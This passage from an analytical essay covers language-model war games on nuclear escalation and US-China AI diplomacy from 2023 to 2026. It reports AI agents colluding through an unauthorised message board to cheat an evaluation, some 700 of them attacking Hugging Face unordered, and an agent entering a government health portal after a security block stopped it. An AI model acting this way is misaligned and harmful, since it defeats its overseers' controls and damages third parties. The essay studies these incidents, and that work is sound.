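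| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline. It usually did what it had announced, tried to avoid a nuclear exchange, and slowly lost ground to opponents that had noticed they could safely pressure it. When there was a deadline, it stayed cautious until the end and then attacked. In one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack on turn 19 of 20, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets, and an accident turned them into full nuclear war.

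A deadline gives a losing side a reason to gamble. If there is always another turn, a leader who escalates has to face the other side's response, and one who holds back may recover later. On the last turn, there is no response to face and no later chance to recover. Cooperation in the repeated race to AGI broke down for a similar reason, once the final round was likely to be near.

These percentages come from very few games. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The probability for Claude's results is also about 6%, but the two sets of results are not independent, because three of Claude's four losses were GPT-5.2's wins.

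The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. The scenarios without a deadline were about the loyalty of allies and the rise of a new power. Those with a deadline included an enemy about to launch a nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and the briefing for the plot included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. A better test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

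### Situation and disposition

Payne argues that the tournament counts against structural theory, because the models behaved very differently under the same balance of forces. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities and finished within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

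But structural theory covers more than the balance of forces. For Fearon and Jervis, a situation is dangerous when striking first brings a large advantage or when waiting means certain loss, and the deadline scenarios changed exactly these things. The median of the highest score that each model reached in a game shows how its disposition combined with the situation:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
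| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 850 | about 850 |
| GPT-5.2 | 175 | 900 |

A score of 175 means moving nuclear weapons forward, and 850 means threatening to destroy cities. Without a deadline, the choice of model mattered a great deal. Under a deadline it hardly mattered, because the cautious model escalated as far as the aggressive one. The made-up figures for friendly and hostile countries illustrated the same kind of interaction, except that here pressure removed the difference between the players instead of revealing it.

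Caution also did not help GPT-5.2 much unless its opponent was cautious too. It avoided nuclear war when it played against a copy of itself, but it lost to Claude in all three of their games without a deadline. This supports the view that one side's peaceful values are not enough.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) separated the effects of the situation from the models' own dispositions more cleanly by varying one fact at a time. The models read about a possible invasion and gave a score from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). Five kinds of war and seven facts with two possible values each made 640 versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered each version 100 times. Raising public support for the war from 25% to 65% added about 26 points to its score, and raising the chance of a quick victory from 30% or less to 70% or more added about 23. International condemnation lowered the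 score by almost 10 points, and heavy civilian deaths mattered less than any other negative consequence.

Four other models mostly responded to the same facts, and most of the models shifted in the same direction. But their average willingness to invade ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini averaged 34.9, so two models from the same company were almost as far apart as any in the experiment. Neither the models' country nor their company explains these differences in average willingness.

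The weight the model gives to public support favors Kant's argument, since an adviser like this would remind leaders of what their citizens want. But the model's information about public opinion comes only from the prompt, so an official who wants a war can write that the public is enthusiastic.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution comes from the part of post-training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters tend to prefer answers that avoid harm. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, the caution comes from the human values of OpenAI and its raters, who were probably thinking about customers rather than nuclear crises. American voters and officials did not decide that one American model should be more willing than another to threaten cities.

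None of these projects shows what people would have done in the same position. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive in some respects, and small changes in the scenario altered their choices. Those models are now very old, and newer models have also replaced the ones used in the benchmarks and in Payne's games, so the figures for particular models are a poor guide to what a government would get today. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to test structural theories, but does not claim that their behaviour directly mirrors that of states or human leaders.

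### How far instructions reduce escalation

An AI adviser's habits would matter less if its users could easily change them. An early war game by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024 alarmed many people. Language models ran eight invented nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. They entered arms races, escalated suddenly and occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model whose developer had not trained it on human ratings.

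Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought the alarm was premature. They repeated the version of the game that starts in peacetime, with a small model from the French company Mistral that had little safety training, and tried changes that any official could make. One was to ask the model to write down, before each move, how it could balance its goals against the risk of provoking others. Another was to ask it to write about ways to de-escalate. They also tried a summary of research on escalation and lower temperatures. Each version ran ten times:

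| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | not given exactly | 8% |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

The requests added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The nations used nuclear weapons about six times in ten games without the request about de-escalation, and never with it.

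This is the best experimental support for the idea that AI serves its user's values, because an official who cares about avoiding war can get more cautious advice by asking for it. Asking for more aggressive advice should work too. In the nuclear benchmark, adding a warning about national survival and a mention of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of choosing a nuclear option by 8 percentage points, and those of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4. The advice would reflect the values of whoever writes the prompt, perhaps a junior staff officer who doesn't know that the wording matters.

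The effect of temperature is harder to reconcile with value amplification. Temperature has no political meaning, yet lowering it almost halved escalation in this game. Two ministries with the same model, instructions and wish for peace could get different advice because their technicians had chosen different temperatures.

Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, so other models might respond less. Tensions still rose during the game in every version, though on the last day the average escalation score was 6.5 with the request about de-escalation, compared with 11.1 without it. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, which matters because a government under attack might not want an adviser that becomes calmer by giving up on the country's defence.

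Instructions help only if the AI system follows them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days. OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone, so they were not amplifying its values. If a government's agents attacked a rival's computers without orders during a crisis, the rival would probably assume the government had ordered it.

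## The United States and China from 2023 to 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company based in New York. If they had attacked a company in Shanghai, American officials would have needed a quick way to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings.

The United States and China have made very few other agreements about AI, and over the same years the United States has tried harder to keep advanced chips out of China. Both countries have powerful AI, their governments disagree about a great deal, and no court can enforce what they promise each other. This makes their relationship the most important real case for testing the rival explanations.

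### From San Francisco to Lima

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. They also restored military communications, some of which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a chronology from China's state broadcaster, CCTV. They discussed the technology's risks and how the world should govern it. The Americans also objected to China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

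Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement in Lima in November 2024. According to the American record, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said they would develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear commitment requires only that a person make the final decision. AI may still look for incoming missiles, estimate what an enemy intends and recommend a response. The commitment would not have ruled out VRYAN, the Soviet program that contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, because VRYAN only advised people.

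### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The talks restarted under President Trump, who agreed to them when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that talking about safety would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. A government can want talks for that reason without trusting the other side.

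China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the visit produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

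The American and Chinese governments' published accounts differ in emphasis. The American account, which Lonergan quotes, announces a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's new name for AI. The Chinese account adds that AI "must be kept under human control". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Reuters, 2026) notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

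The governments left most of the details for November. Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to CCTV, that they had been very short of time. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said the governments still had to define a serious risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

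Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue only as planned for November.

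Bessent described the most definite result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, back in Washington, he said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi speaks more generally about guarding against security risks and keeping AI under human control.

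If Bessent's account is right, the pledge extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to conventional war, but it is much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. The word "involved" covers even an officer who approves a list of targets at one a minute. Limiting the pledge to "major" decisions also allows small autonomous attacks and automated self-defence, which could start a war before anyone decided to.

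### Controls on chips and models

Throughout this period the United States limited what China could use to build AI. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which American companies design. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of the best chips to China, along with the equipment to make them. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the month before that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

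New restrictions often came within weeks of a meeting:

| Meeting | Restriction |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | The US tightened its chip controls four weeks earlier |
| Geneva, May 2024 | The US revoked some licences to sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei a week earlier |
| Lima, November 2024 | The US restricted memory chips and more chipmaking equipment two weeks later |
| Washington, September 2026 | China proposed controls on AI exports the following month |
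| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A US rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day |

The table leaves out an important exception. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A country can therefore loosen its controls when the other side has something to withhold.

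Trump has also been more willing than Biden to sell chips to China. In December 2025 he decided to let Nvidia sell it the H200, a chip one step below Nvidia's best. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build up its own industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind".

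Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department rule that took effect during the Shenzhen summit closes this gap. AsiaOne reported that the new restrictions also cover advanced chips in those data centres. In the same month, Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reported that Washington had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Microsoft had already been offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its customers.

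In October 2026, between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, China proposed its own export controls on AI technology. Both governments were therefore willing to restrict trade in AI while setting up a dialogue about its risks.

### Why nuclear control was easier than slowing down

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Lonergan adds that the measures would not change the balance of AI power and include no way to enforce or verify them, so they are not arms control.

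Either government gives up very little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Suppose that automating its launch decision would benefit a country by 2, because it could react faster, but harm it by 10, because accidental war would be more likely. The country is better off by 8 if it keeps humans in control, whatever its rival does. It can make the promise without trust or inspectors because it would keep humans in control anyway.

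Slowing down is different because it can require an unusual amount of trust. Suppose that each country that slows down makes both safer, which is worth 3 to each. A country that slows down alone also loses 10 as its rival pulls ahead, and the rival gains another 2. Each country therefore gets 6 if both slow down and 0 if neither does. If only one does, it gets −7 and its rival gets 5. These payoffs make the situation a stag hunt in which a country should slow down only if it is more than 87.5% sure that its rival will too.

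The two countries would also find it hard to agree on the terms of a slowdown. If both stopped where they are now, the United States would keep its lead for good. If the slowdown applied only to the most advanced models, China could catch up. Neither government talks as if it would accept terms that favor the other. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

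The nuclear promise took until November 2024, which is odd if it was so easy. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022. In the meantime, China used its participation in talks as leverage, and in July 2024 it suspended separate nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The delay seems to have come from the quarrel between the two governments rather than from any wish to automate nuclear war.

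A promise that each side would keep anyway may still do some good. American generals who believe that China has automated its retaliation have a stronger argument for automating their own. The promise weakens that argument a little, though the generals could reply that China might automate in secret, as the Soviet Union did with Dead Hand.

### What a warning channel can do

The new channel has a Cold War model, the direct line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the line, which opened that August and carried written messages. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CCTV that people in the industry had discussed something similar for AI.

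Recent mistakes show why both governments might want one. CCTV recounts a CNN report from September 2026 about an American patrol on the high seas. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the resulting intelligence report described the ship as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board it when an officer rechecked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped write it. A human was in charge throughout, so the Shenzhen pledge would not have prevented the mistake. If the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had gone ahead, a prompt explanation might have mattered a great deal.

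But Beijing would have to believe the explanation. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. In Fearon's theory, statements do not change the risk of war if they carry no penalty for the state making them.

Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered it. If Washington would apologize after 90% of accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks, an apology lowers the probability that the break-in was deliberate only to 47%. Now suppose each apology has to include the agents' records and the means of shutting them down. Washington would still apologize after 90% of accidents, but perhaps after only 10% of deliberate attacks, since sending that information would ruin the attack. An apology would then lower the probability to 10%.

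The rules that negotiators put off until November therefore matter more than the channel. A warning is convincing if it contains something an attacker would not give away. Records of an advanced model's behaviour could serve this purpose, but they may also reveal secrets about how the model works.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials see hotlines as most useful in a crisis, but Chinese officials have tended to treat them as a reward for good relations. If that hasn't changed, the AI channel may work well for accidents in quiet times but fail during a dispute over Taiwan.

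### A new president and the same rivalry

The change from Biden to Trump in January 2025 is only a partial test of how much individual leaders matter, because Xi led China throughout.

Diplomats and national security officials had represented the United States in Geneva, while under Trump the Treasury Secretary handled AI alongside tariffs. Biden's government had promoted international commitments on AI safety, but Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump was also much warmer towards Xi in public. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the two men holding hands and briefly embracing.

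The main policies stayed the same. Both presidents restricted China's access to the best chips, wanted the United States to stay ahead, and endorsed human control over the gravest military decisions. Neither agreed to slow AI down. In one interview, Bessent defended both the military pledge and the American lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

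This pattern suggests that a president has a good deal of influence over the terms of access, such as which chip China may buy, but less over the aim of staying ahead. A president who saw China differently might have more influence over that aim. Biden and Trump both regarded China as America's main competitor, so the change from one to the other did not test the effect of the value that matters most here.

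### Allies that build AI

The United States restricts friendly countries' access to AI chips much less than China's. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could buy American chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were barred from buying them. Trump's administration scrapped the rule in May 2025 but kept the restrictions on China.

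Washington did not base the list on friendship alone. Poland is a NATO ally and Israel is one of America's closest partners, yet both were in the middle group. One concern was that chips sent to some friendly countries might end up in China, so Washington also judged how well each government could control what happened to the chips.

The United States also shares more about testing with its allies than with China. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would test models together, and the institutes later examined some American models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped only to exchange good practice with China.

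This comparison is weaker than it looks, because no ally has an AI industry that could overtake America's. France's Mistral is well behind the leading American companies, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. So the United States may be relaxed about its allies' AI because they are friendly or because their AI industries lag behind its own.

Two older cases are more helpful because an ally did have the technology. British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with anyone, including Britain. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

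The other case is Japan, which overtook the United States in making memory chips in the 1980s. Washington pressed Japan into an agreement on chip prices and market access in 1986, then put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics because Japan had broken the agreement. American officials also objected when Japan's Fujitsu tried to buy the chipmaker Fairchild, partly for national security reasons, even though French-controlled Schlumberger already owned Fairchild.

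The United States guarded its lead against Britain and Japan, both friends, but did not prepare to fight either. It therefore seems to want to be ahead of friends and rivals alike. The relationship determines what losing the lead would mean, and so whether this desire leads to a trade dispute or to plans for war.

### How well each explanation fits

The United States and China cooperated more between 2023 and 2026, although their governments' values did not obviously converge. This is hard to explain if cooperation depends on agreement about matters such as democracy, censorship and Taiwan. A better explanation from values is that governments can cooperate on one thing they both want, even if they disagree about the rest. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told CCTV that the United States and the Soviet Union could work together against nuclear war because neither wanted it, and that no country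 wants AI to take over. This fits what the two governments agreed on but doesn't explain the timing, since neither wanted AI to take over in 2023 either.

Structural theory better explains what stayed the same. It predicts that two great powers with no world government above them will guard their relative strength whoever leads them, and will avoid promises that would hurt them if the other side cheated. The chip controls survived a change of president, and the agreements require little of either side and are easy to leave. But the lack of a world government is constant, so it cannot explain what changed. Structural theorists would also not have expected Trump to sell the H200 to America's main rival, although they might reply that he wanted to keep China dependent on American chips.

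The technology offers the most natural explanation of the timing, since a channel for AI incidents makes more sense once incidents have happened. In May 2024 AI systems mostly answered questions. By the summer of 2026, agents were breaking into computers without orders. According to CCTV, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal in June after a security block had stopped it from collecting data. Technological determinism also predicts that competition will push both countries' armed forces to adopt AI, and in early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a shift to "AI-first" warfare. But the technology does not explain why the United States sells the same chip to Japan and not to China.

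Deterrence theory predicts that two nuclear powers will avoid war and take special care over nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have done both. The rare-earths truce also fits the theory, since each side dropped a measure after the other showed it could do serious economic harm. The record gives less support to MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. MAIM requires a defined level of AI that a country would refuse to tolerate, and the agreements do not name one for either country.

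The absence of war is weak evidence for any of these theories. If one theory puts the chance of war between the two countries at 2% a year and another at 0.2%, the probability of three peaceful years is 94% under the first and 99.4% under the second. Someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should now put the second at about 51%. Telling them apart this way would take decades of peace or evidence from many pairs of countries.

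The increase in cooperation is hardly better evidence, because several possible causes changed at nearly the same time. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, the United States got a new president, the two countries called a truce in their trade war, and AI became far more capable. Any of these could have produced the new dialogue. Some of the evidence is also secret. If either government has prepared to sabotage the other's data centres, or has privately promised not to, historians may not find out for decades.

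### Optimists and sceptics

People who expect more cooperation usually mean that the two countries will talk and exchange warnings. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who leads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood that the channel for this was already operating. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people involved on both sides and found them more hopeful than a few months before. One of them, California state senator Jerry McNerney, thought Washington might move slowly but his state could go first and build some trust.

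Lonergan is more cautious. She classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental war. The Soviet Union and the United States took many such steps while remaining enemies. Both China and the United States worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions, but China's leaders also see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power. The two governments could therefore both speak of "AI risk" while worrying about different things.

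Sceptics mostly doubt that the two countries will slow down AI development. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before Xi's visit, doubted that the leaders would agree to do so but did not rule it out, because fear of a catastrophe had moved AI to the top of their agenda. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) likewise thought that neither country was ready to slow down but they had plenty to discuss. These positions are compatible with Rudd's, because a government can welcome warnings about accidents while still racing to develop AI.

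In a Caixin commentary, Abiri suggests a step between the two. A system for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful model. Shared release tests would slow each country somewhat, but much less than a pause would.

The talks may not last long enough to get that far. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as tests of a fragile détente. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will discuss the tariff truce. Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it, as the dispute over Taiwan interrupted military communications in 2022.
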